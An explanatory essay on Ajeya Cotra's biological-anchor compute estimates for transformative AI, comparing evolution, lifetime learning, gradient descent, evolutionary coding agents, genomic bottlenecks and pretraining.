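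Cotra's lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. She estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second and that an intelligent person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra did not use that figure directly in her forecast. Existing AI systems needed much more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, had 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which engineers would need extra computation to supply. Cotra multiplied the figure by a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, which gave a median of 10^27.

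AlphaStar had already used about 10^23 FLOP, and companies could have afforded much more if they had expected a large profit, yet nobody had produced transformative AI. She therefore ruled out amounts below 10^23 and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27. This raised her median to 10^28, which is ten thousand times the product of the brain's speed and the seconds lived. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, wrote in a 2022 summary that using the brain's speed gives about 10^27, but that figure already includes the thousandfold increase.

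The brain's speed is very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite estimates from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. A lifetime of brain activity could therefore take from 10^21 to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

### Why the two anchors are so far apart

Before any adjustment, the evolution anchor is 10^17 times the lifetime anchor. Seven of the orders of magnitude come from time, since evolution took 10^16 seconds and a person takes 10^9 seconds to mature. The other ten come from the number of animals, since 10^21 worms together perform far more computation than one human brain, even though each worm performs far less.

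The anchors also measure different things. The lifetime anchor covers only what a child does with a brain that evolution has already organised and equipped to learn from few examples. The evolution anchor includes the search that produced that brain, so it counts an enormous number of animals that contributed nothing to us. Engineers would need something like the lifetime figure if they had a learning system as good as a newborn's, but they might need something like the evolution figure if they could only vary their designs at random and select the best.

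Cotra gave most of her weight to anchors between these two, because she thought neither was the best guide to what engineers would need with the methods of 2020. For three of these anchors, she imagined a neural network that did about ten times as much computation per second as a brain, and she extrapolated how much data it would need from existing networks. The three differ in horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. The genome anchor also has a long horizon, but its network has only about 750 million adjustable numbers, one for each byte of the human genome.

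| Anchor | Median FLOP | Probability Cotra gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after her adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

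### How far real training runs have got

The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a language model from xAI. Some newer models may have used more, but developers often don't publish the figure, and Epoch AI sometimes has to infer it from a model's test scores. Not every leading model needs such a large run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports a statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. A reply to the post points out that, because the statement covers only "most" of the models, the largest ones could still have used more.

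By Cotra's estimates, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 500 human lifetimes but only about 50 seconds of evolution. That is 14 orders of magnitude less than her estimate for all of evolution, and 15 to 25 less than Shulman and Bostrom's totals. Even if an undisclosed model used a hundred times as much computation as Grok 4, it would still fall 12 orders of magnitude short of Cotra's estimate.

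Bigger data centres can't close this gap. AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP cost about a million dollars, so 10^41 FLOP would have cost 10^24 dollars at the same price, or roughly ten billion years of the world's economic output. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra expected the price of computation to fall by a factor of about a million before levelling off, which would still leave a cost of ten thousand years of output. Engineers would therefore have to repeat evolution much more efficiently than nature did.

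There is some evidence that engineers' methods are already more efficient than natural selection. Cotra pointed out that AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than one second of evolution, so if engineers' methods were no better than natural selection, it should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. Programs had also made substantial progress in recognising objects and controlling movement with far less computation than evolution used. Partly for these reasons, she estimated about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. The comparison with AlphaStar somewhat favours engineers, however, because evolution produced animals that could do many things at once, while AlphaStar was trained to play only one game.

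### The cost of bodies and a world

None of these figures includes the computation needed to simulate bodies and a physical world, which evolution already had. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a review in which Jennifer Lin argues that rerunning evolution would also require a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs as wide as evolution's, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the environment. She doesn't expect the technology to be an obstacle, but thinks the simulation could be a significant part of the total computation.

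Nuño Sempere suggested two existing simulations as rough guides. The computer game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and a detailed simulation of the Earth's atmosphere ran on a machine capable of about 4 × 10^13. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running either for the whole of evolution would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10^41.

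But that is the computation needed for a single game or a single atmosphere, without 10^21 animals in it. If every worm needed its own simulation as demanding as Minecraft, the total would be about 5 × 10^48 FLOP, nearly all of it for the surroundings. A shared world would take much less. Using as much computation for the world as for the brains would only double the total, and would allow about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for each square metre of the Earth's surface. That might be plenty for a few large animals, but by Cotra's count each square metre would have to hold two million worms.

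The blogger Meandering Moose considered a much more detailed simulation, since evolution works by changing molecules of DNA. The blogger allowed one operation per second for each atom in ten billion people, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, and arrived at 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation per atom is much too low, but they also doubt that every atom in every human mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

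Shulman and Bostrom's reply, that a designed environment could be far simpler than nature, applies to all of these figures. They add that engineers could probably test a creature's abilities with far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole natural lifespan would take. Cotra likewise expected the environment to take substantially less computation to run than the system being trained. This is clearly right for a model that learns from text, since reading out stored text takes almost no computation, but it is less clear for creatures that must learn by acting on a world and on one another.

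Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest environment that would be enough, then gave up. They couldn't decide how much detail it needed, how large it should be, or which periods of Earth's history it could skip. They also noticed that using a smaller world defeats the purpose of the estimate, which was to start from what evolution actually did. The Earth was sufficient to produce human intelligence, but a simplified world that needs less computation is useful only if it keeps everything essential. People who think intelligence depends on a body and surroundings will expect less simplification to remove something essential than people who think it depends mainly on the brain.

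### Other corrections to the evolution figure

Ege Erdil avoided counting neurons altogether and started from energy. The Earth has a budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, called Landauer's limit. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, close to that of outer space, the budget would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then reduced this by:

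- two or three orders of magnitude, because each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four or five, because real systems are much less efficient than the limit;
- two or three, because most of the energy plays no part in evolution;
- two, because the Earth's surface is about a hundred times warmer than 3 kelvin.

His result was about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. His ranges would allow anything from 10^43 to 10^46.

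Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human brain or body and obtained upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. But a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and using all of Erdil's energy budget at that efficiency for a billion years would give about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The published bounds are more than six orders of magnitude lower, so they can't follow from the method described without further large reductions. Ahuja and Schmidt released the work as a draft and warn that converting energy into FLOP in this way may be fundamentally flawed.

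Estimates based on energy don't set an upper limit on the computation a simulation would need either, because a computer may use far more energy to simulate a natural process than the process itself uses.

The observation selection effect could raise the figure too. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a million, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP becomes about 10^47. Using Hanson's model of how often expanding civilisations arise, Erdil estimated that the correction is likely no more than six orders of magnitude. He also argued that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter all appeared in the last 10 million years, since hard steps would typically be much further apart than that. Both conclusions depend on the model, and the second also holds only if earlier brains had no rare feature that made those abilities possible.

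### What became of Cotra's forecast

Cotra combined her anchors with predictions of how quickly computation would become cheaper, how much companies would spend on it, and how much more efficient training methods would become. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040. According to the 2026 retrospective, the original date is no longer plausible.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to underestimating how quickly training methods would become more efficient, using a comparison John Crox made in 2025. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective computation (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7, because developers had 3.6 times as much computation each year and used it 3 times as efficiently.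 The forecasters had expected efficiency to improve by only about 30% a year, and this underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude.

Cotra based her prediction mostly on one study of programs that classify images. The study found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not yet measure their progress towards it directly. She said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the available gains.

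Critics disagreed about whether Cotra's report was too cautious. Marius Hobbhahn correctly guessed that efficiency would improve faster than she expected, and proposed cutting the evolution anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary methods are inefficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abandon the anchors because he expected new kinds of algorithm to make the calculations irrelevant. According to the retrospective, no such algorithm had appeared by 2026, but progress had been fast enough to support his view that 2050 was too late a forecast.

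None of this shows whether evolution used 10^41 FLOP. Cotra's main error was about how quickly engineers would improve, which doesn't affect how many worms there were or what their neurons did. The evolution anchor also had little influence on her forecast. According to the retrospective, the dates barely change if the only anchor kept is the one for a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days.

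Building a human-level machine with 10^28 FLOP would not refute Cotra's estimate, because she offered 10^41 as an amount that would very probably be enough, not as the minimum. A failed attempt with 10^41 FLOP would count against the estimate, but nobody can afford to make one. For now, researchers can improve it only by better estimating how many animals have lived and how much computation a neuron does.

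## How engineers can search faster than natural selection

Nobody can perform the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra allowed for evolution, so engineers who hope to match evolution's result need a search that makes more progress with each trial. How much they can improve on natural selection depends on how much progress it makes in each generation.

### What one generation can add

Natural selection tests only whole organisms, so a single life reveals little about any one trait. If a deer with slightly better hearing and a slightly weaker heart drowns in a flood, we can't separate the effects of its hearing, its heart and the flood from that one death. The benefit of better hearing shows up only as an average over many deer and generations.

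Biologists have tried to express this slow gain in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) proposes a measure by which a population gains one bit if half of it has blue eyes and half brown, and selection eventually leaves only blue. He argues that if each pair has N offspring on average, the long-term gain across all traits combined is less than about log2(N/2) bits per generation. This limit is about one bit for four offspring and two bits for eight.

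The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and only the fitter half survives to breed. If the bits start at random, the average organism has G/2 good ones, with a standard deviation of half the square root of G. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. Worden takes the human genome to hold about 10^8 bits, and at that size the first cull raises the average by about 4,000 good bits.

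Sexual reproduction mixes the survivors' genomes, so their children vary almost as much as the previous generation did, and the next round of selection can achieve a similar gain. The population therefore gains on the order of √G bits per generation. Without sex, children are copies of their parents apart from new mutations. Descendants of the best few soon replace everyone else, and further progress has to wait for more mutations, most of which are harmful. MacKay found that such a population gains at most about one bit per generation.

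Worden rejects the assumption that fitness is a sum. Cells get energy from a cycle of chemical reactions, each of which needs its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, the others can't make up for it. Brains likewise need the right kinds of cell to connect to each other. Fitness in such cases is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero, so Worden thinks the limit stays near one bit per generation even with sexual reproduction. By his estimate, the last two million years, or some 80,000 human generations, added less than 80,000 bits (about 10 kilobytes) to the design of the brain. He concludes that the mammalian brain already contained nearly all of the design.

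*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) gives a more general result, which suggests that Worden's limit is too strict. It measures the information gained through selection by how far selection shifts the probable outcomes of evolution from what chance alone would produce. It proves that the gain per generation can't exceed the number of parents chosen by selection times a measure of how much fitness varies. Strong selection on one gene may yield only one bit per unit of that variation, whereas weak selection can yield up to as many bits as there are individuals. Many real traits depend on many genes with tiny effects, which is the case that allows the larger gain. But this is an upper bound, and Worden's point about parts that must fit together is a reason to expect real populations to fall well short of it.

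The bound is easiest to apply to engineering when calculated for each parent. If the fitter half of a population breeds equally and the other half doesn't breed, the measure of variation is exactly one bit, so each choice of a parent adds at most one bit, however large and complicated the parent is. Hledík and colleagues note that the same proportionality applies to genetic algorithms, which are programs that imitate natural selection, so an engineer who uses one gets more information mainly by running more tests.

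### A slope for every weight

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts each weight using its slope, which is how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Software can find the slopes for all the weights in a billion-weight network by working backwards from the error, which takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

As a simple example, suppose a network has n weights, each with one best value, and the error is the sum of the squared gaps between the weights and those values. The error is then the squared distance from the current weights to the best ones, and the slope for each weight is twice its gap. Subtracting a quarter of the slope from every weight halves every gap, so one step halves the distance, whether n is two or a billion.

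A mutation instead nudges all the weights at random, and we keep the result only if the error falls. With many weights, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the correct one. If there are n weights, typically only about 1/√n of a nudge's length points towards or away from the target. A nudge a tenth as long as the distance to the target helps only if more than a twentieth of its length points at the target, which quickly becomes very unlikely as n grows. Smaller nudges help more often but make less progress each time. With the best nudge size, adjusted as the target gets closer, halving the distance takes about 3.4n trials.

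| Number of weights | Chance that a nudge of a tenth of the distance helps | Mutations tried to halve the distance, at the best size | Gradient steps to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 340 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 million | 34,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | less than 1 in 10^500 | 3.4 million | 1 |

Even allowing for the extra computation in each gradient step, gradient descent needs less computation by a factor roughly equal to the number of weights. The example overstates this advantage, because the slopes of a real network rarely point straight at the best solution and training takes many steps. Evolution also tests many organisms at once and can combine their good mutations through sex. Still, gradient descent is much faster where slopes can be calculated, because one calculation can return a billion numbers while a trial returns only one. Some differences have no slope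 to calculate, such as the difference between four legs and six, but selection can still favor one over the other if both kinds of animal can breed.

Engineers can also improve on natural selection without using slopes. Turing observed that evolution repeats failed trials, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that it also makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Much of its selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. In a very dangerous environment, intelligence helps animals less, because they die before they can benefit from what they learn. An engineer could remove the parasites and the danger, and set intelligence tests that gradually become harder.

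### Why evolution left room for improvement

If a better brain is possible, why hasn't evolution produced it? In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. They devised it for drugs and other interventions meant to improve healthy people, and they suggest three kinds of answer: the tradeoffs have changed, our goals differ from evolution's, or evolution could not reach the improvement. All three also apply to machines.

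Energy is the clearest case of a changed tradeoff. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy could have done more harm than good. Engineers, however, can buy more electricity. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains at 20 watts each.

The birth canal, which upright walking keeps narrow, also limited how large a newborn's head could be, whereas a computer can fill a building. But we shouldn't expect too much from size alone. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans, so brain size is associated with only about a tenth of the variation in ability.

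The second kind of answer is that evolution did not select for what engineers want. Greater mathematical ability might have left our ancestors with fewer children, but that doesn't matter to an engineer who wants a machine to prove theorems. Bostrom and Sandberg warn, however, that if we can't name any way in which a change would have reduced fitness, we should suspect that we have missed a drawback. Sleep, for example, saves energy, which matters less to a machine, but it also has other functions that scientists understand poorly. A designer who leaves out everything resembling sleep might therefore leave out something useful.

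Finally, engineers can make some improvements that evolution can't. DNA codes for proteins, which work in water with weak chemical forces, so an animal is very unlikely to evolve high-performance silicon chips. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, and an optical fibre carries them about two million times as fast. Bostrom and Sandberg ask us to check whether evolution could have achieved the same effect by other means. Brains partly compensate for slow signals by having billions of cells work at once, so faster signals don't make a computer two million times as intelligent.

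Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change would make worse even though some large change would improve it. The human appendix may be an example. We might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so selection can't shrink it away gradually. An engineer can remove a part all at once. Other improvements haven't had time to evolve. People have had writing for only a few thousand years, which is very little time for natural selection to reshape the brain around it.

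These answers remove one reason for pessimism, the idea that anything better would already exist. They don't show that engineers can build a mind, because the challenge concerns changes to a system that already works. Bostrom and Sandberg observe that fitting new wheels to a car is far easier than designing a car from scratch.

### What artificial evolution has produced

Programmers have run artificial evolution for decades, with some impressive but narrow results. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray released a self-copying program, 80 instructions long, into a simulated computer called Tierra. Its descendants soon included parasites of only 45 instructions, which had lost the ability to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead. In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues used a similar system, Avida, to evolve programs that performed logical operations. The hardest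 operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler ones, and in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest. This supports Shulman and Bostrom's idea of gradually harder tests. But neither system has produced anything like the general intelligence of an animal.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, replaces blind mutation with changes made by a language model. The system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The best correct programs are added to the population and become the starting point for further changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system also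 preserves variety, for instance in the length and complexity of programs, so that the descendants of one early success don't fill the population.

AlphaEvolve has produced useful and sometimes new results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, faster code for multiplying matrices, and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's applications. Mathematicians have also used it to establish new limits on how closely any fast algorithm can be guaranteed to approximate the best answer to certain problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of places. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces an open version and reports that the system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also did better than two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with equal budgets.

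People still write the problem statement, the first program and the evaluator, and choosing what to reward can be the hardest part. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Natural selection needs no written evaluator, because an animal that can't cope with its surroundings dies or fails to breed. Nobody knows how to write an evaluator for general intelligence that both takes little compute to run and is hard to cheat.

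The scores may also be a poor guide to what has evolved. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although edits that changed a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, so the searches evidently repeated themselves even with a language model proposing the edits. The best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the 100 rounds in each run didn't lead to it.

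Some of the gains disappeared under new tests. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programming solutions on hidden cases, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, improving on the visible tests but not in general. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its visible score had risen. Pelleriti and colleagues did not test AlphaEvolve, and longer runs might give different results. They also cite Gideoni and colleagues, who showed that simple methods can match elaborate evolutionary ones.

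AlphaEvolve is therefore weak evidence that engineers could repeat evolution with little computation. Its mutations come from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing and code, so it starts with knowledge that natural selection lacked. It is better evidence that informed guesses can make an evolutionary search practical when solutions can be tested automatically but there is no gradient to guide the search.

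### Searching over designs as well as weights

Subtracting the savings in the table from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is open to a serious objection. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose design is already fixed, while evolution also varied bodies, how embryos grow brains, and the rules by which those brains learn. An animal's genome doesn't list the strength of each connection in its brain, and many of those strengths change as the animal learns. Gradient descent therefore replaces something closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution as a whole.

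Engineers do the rest of the search themselves. They choose the layers, the pattern of connections and the error to reduce, then train the network and see how well it works, much as Turing expected experimenters to do with child machines. This is slow because they must train each design to judge it. But they can try ideas on small networks first, and they can copy a good idea from an unrelated design, which evolution can rarely do in animals. Training methods have improved much faster than Cotra expected, which is encouraging. But those gains came from improving designs that already worked, so they don't show whether the same approach would find a missing ingredient that nobody has thought of.

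The size of the genome at least limits how much evolution's wider search could have recorded in our DNA. The human genome can hold at most 750 million bytes, the figure behind Cotra's genome anchor. Hledík and colleagues think selection has probably put far less information there, and much of it must concern livers, bones and immune systems. But a short answer can still be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess. The genome also needs a living cell, and then a body, to build a brain, and these supply a great deal that the DNA doesn't specify.

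Evolutionary coding agents could take over part of this wider search, because a learning rule can be written as a program and these agents can improve programs without using slopes. Each candidate rule would still have to train a network before it could be scored, so testing could easily use up the computation saved on proposing good changes.

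## What genes supply, what learning supplies and what training data replace

To compare gradient descent fairly with a child's learning, we need some idea of how much the child inherited.

### Why genes can't list the brain's connections

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared the information in the human genome with the information in the brain's wiring. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome can hold

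3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits,

or the 750 million bytes behind Cotra's genome anchor. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with at least a thousand connections, called synapses, which makes 10^14 synapses. To say where one synapse leads, we have to pick one neuron out of 10^11, which takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. A complete list would therefore take

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly too high on these figures, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the difference.

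A genome has room to specify every connection in a small enough brain. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which ones connect to which needs only about 91,000 entries. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

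Human genes have to specify rules instead. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can produce a grid of any size. Other rules depend on cell-surface molecules that growing nerve fibres use to find their targets. Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on what can pass from one generation to the next.

The calculation shows that genes don't contain the list, but experience need not supply everything they leave out. A person would have to take in nearly 4 million bits every second to absorb 3.7 × 10^15 bits in the 10^9 seconds that Cotra allowed for growing up. Much of the detail is probably accidental. If a rule connects each neuron to about a tenth of its neighbours, it may not matter which tenth, so a brain could contain far less useful information than the full list does.

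### What animals can do without learning

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate and doesn't come from clever learning algorithms. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. His best example is an experiment with deer mice, because it separates inheritance from upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups raised by mothers of another species grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

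He also explains why natural selection would favour this. Suppose that one species' young perform at 98% of the adult level at birth, while another's start at 50% and need a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. Learning becomes worthwhile when surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal could inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the local groves are.

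Genes and learning usually work together. Rats have brain cells that become active when the rat is in particular places, and together these cells form a kind of map. A map emerges the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so the ability to make one seems to be innate, but the pup has to learn the contents of each map.

Humans are the hardest case for Zador's argument, because he accepts that we may spend more time learning than any other animal. He suggests that innate circuits help children learn language, but he offers much less evidence for this than for innate burrow-digging. The size of the genome doesn't support his argument either, because 750 million bytes could hold a large set of instincts or a very good general method of learning. We can find out which it holds only by studying how young animals behave, and the answer differs between species.

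Zador uses the argument to reinterpret how engineers train neural networks. One system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get that many. Zador thinks people misunderstand such training when they compare it only with childhood. A network that starts with random weights has to acquire both what animals inherit and what they learn, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name as "supervised learning".

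### Passing a skill through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a skill could pass through such a bottleneck. They used a large neural network that performed a task, like a brain, and a small one that corresponded to a genome. Every neuron in the large network had a label made of binary digits. The small network used the labels of two neurons to calculate the strength of the connection between those neurons. Running it on every pair produced all the weights of the large network.

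The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. They used the small network to generate a new large one and repeated the cycle, running 500 rounds on the handwritten-digit task. They then measured how well a newly generated large network performed before it was trained.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
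|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour pictures of ten kinds of thing | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the arrangement of the connections mattered as well as their typical strengths.

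The method also worked for learning by trial and error. A network compressed about 3,500-fold played the video game BeamRider very well without training. In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run forward as fast as possible. Networks trained in the ordinary way often found odd solutions, such as gliding along on the cheetah's back. Networks generated after about fivefold compression ran normally from the first attempt, and they adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. A small genome may therefore help by excluding tricks that work in only one setting.

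These experiments show that compact rules can carry a skill, but they reproduce only part of what a child inherits. In the picture task, the generated networks started at a higher level but then learned no faster than random ones. A genome for handwritten digits slightly slowed learning when the new task was recognising clothes. The picture genome transferred better, helping as much with reading house numbers as copying all the weights did, but with 92 times fewer values.

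The compression is also far below the human brain's factor of 600,000, although the method should compress larger networks more, because the labels grow very slowly as neurons are added. Shuvaev and colleagues also improved each "genome" using weights that the large network had learned, whereas animals don't write what they learn into their DNA. The researchers acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic and say they chose it for efficiency.

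### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Engineers can build in some innate structure by hand. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same feature detectors everywhere in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. But nobody knows how to write down everything a newborn's brain contains. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, thinks pretraining can substitute for that innate structure.

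In an October 2025 essay, which MarketNews reposted, Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution" and a possible solution to the cold start problem. A network with random weights almost never does anything right, so trial and error gives it nothing to build on. Later that month, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had run into this problem at OpenAI. He worked there on a program meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it succeeded too rarely to learn. Such agents work much better now that developers build them on pretrained language models.

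Karpathy's example of what evolution provides is a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. Engineers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate what people have put on the internet. He compares the result to a ghost rather than an animal. In his view, pretraining both gives the network knowledge and builds internal circuits for solving problems. He suspects the knowledge sometimes gets in the way, and would like to remove much of it, leaving a "cognitive core".

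Patel challenged the comparison between pretraining and evolution by citing the genome's size. He argued that if DNA can't hold the brain's connections, evolution must have given us a way to find knowledge more than the knowledge itself, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge. He put the genome at three gigabytes, which is four times too high, but the smaller correct figure strengthens his argument. Karpathy largely agreed, but answered that pretraining also produces ways of learning. A pretrained model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its input without changing its weights.

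They are both partly right. The version of the language model Llama 3 that they discussed has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is nearly 190 times as much as the human genome could hold, so pretraining is not limited to as little information as the genome, and a model can store facts that no animal could inherit. But pretraining resembles evolution in that it lets learning by reward start from something that already works some of the time.

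### Sutton's objection

Karpathy was partly answering Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Patel had interviewed Sutton in September 2025 in *Richard Sutton*. Sutton objects that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He argued that animals never get examples of the correct action, and that an infant waves its hands, moves its eyes and finds out what follows. Squirrels learn all about their world without going to school, and he thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

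Patel replied that children imitate adults, and that people learn skills such as hunting seals by copying their elders, because nobody could work out every step alone. Sutton agreed that people learn seal hunting this way but thought imitation was a small addition to trial and error. He also denied that imitating text gives a model a useful starting point. He argued that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at a truth the learner can later check, and that a model that only continues text has no goal that would make an answer right or wrong.

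His other reason was historical. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually do best. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but researchers who do so become attached to it, and methods that learn from experience overtake theirs.

Patel answered a week later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. The Go program AlphaGo first learned from human games, while its successor AlphaZero used none. AlphaZero was better, but both were better than any human, so human data were unnecessary for Go but not a dead end. Language models that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad had learned partly from rewards for correct solutions, and he thinks they could not have won without first imitating human text.

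This seems the stronger argument about whether pretraining is useful. A pretrained model's contents let it begin earning rewards, whatever we call them. But the examples come from games and mathematics, where a computer can apply the rules exactly. Sutton had already told Patel that mathematics differs from the physical world, whose workings a learner has to discover.

By 2026, the two sides were closer. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton still said that no animal learns from labelled examples. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but the child has to find out how to move its tongue to say so. But he also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and called language models a scientific breakthrough in "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Khurram Javed, his former student and the co-founder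 of their company, Oak Lab, did not object to pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

Most language models go through a long pretraining and then a period of use in which their weights stay fixed. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) contrast them with animals, which adapt over seconds, hours and years as well as over evolutionary time. Javed mentioned exceptions, including a code-completion model that its developer updates using data from many users. Updating a model on one person's examples as they arrive tends to destroy what it already knows. Sutton and Javed think they can prevent this by letting each weight change at its own rate and by continually adding new random units, but this is still a plan, and they expect to have to train a new model from scratch to do it.

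### A child's words and a model's words

Researchers often take 100 million words as a generous estimate of what a child hears while learning a language. Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. English text averages about three quarters of a word per token, so this is roughly 11 trillion words, or 110,000 times what the child hears. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 85,000 years to read that much, which fits Patel's estimate that models train on tens of thousands of years of human experience.

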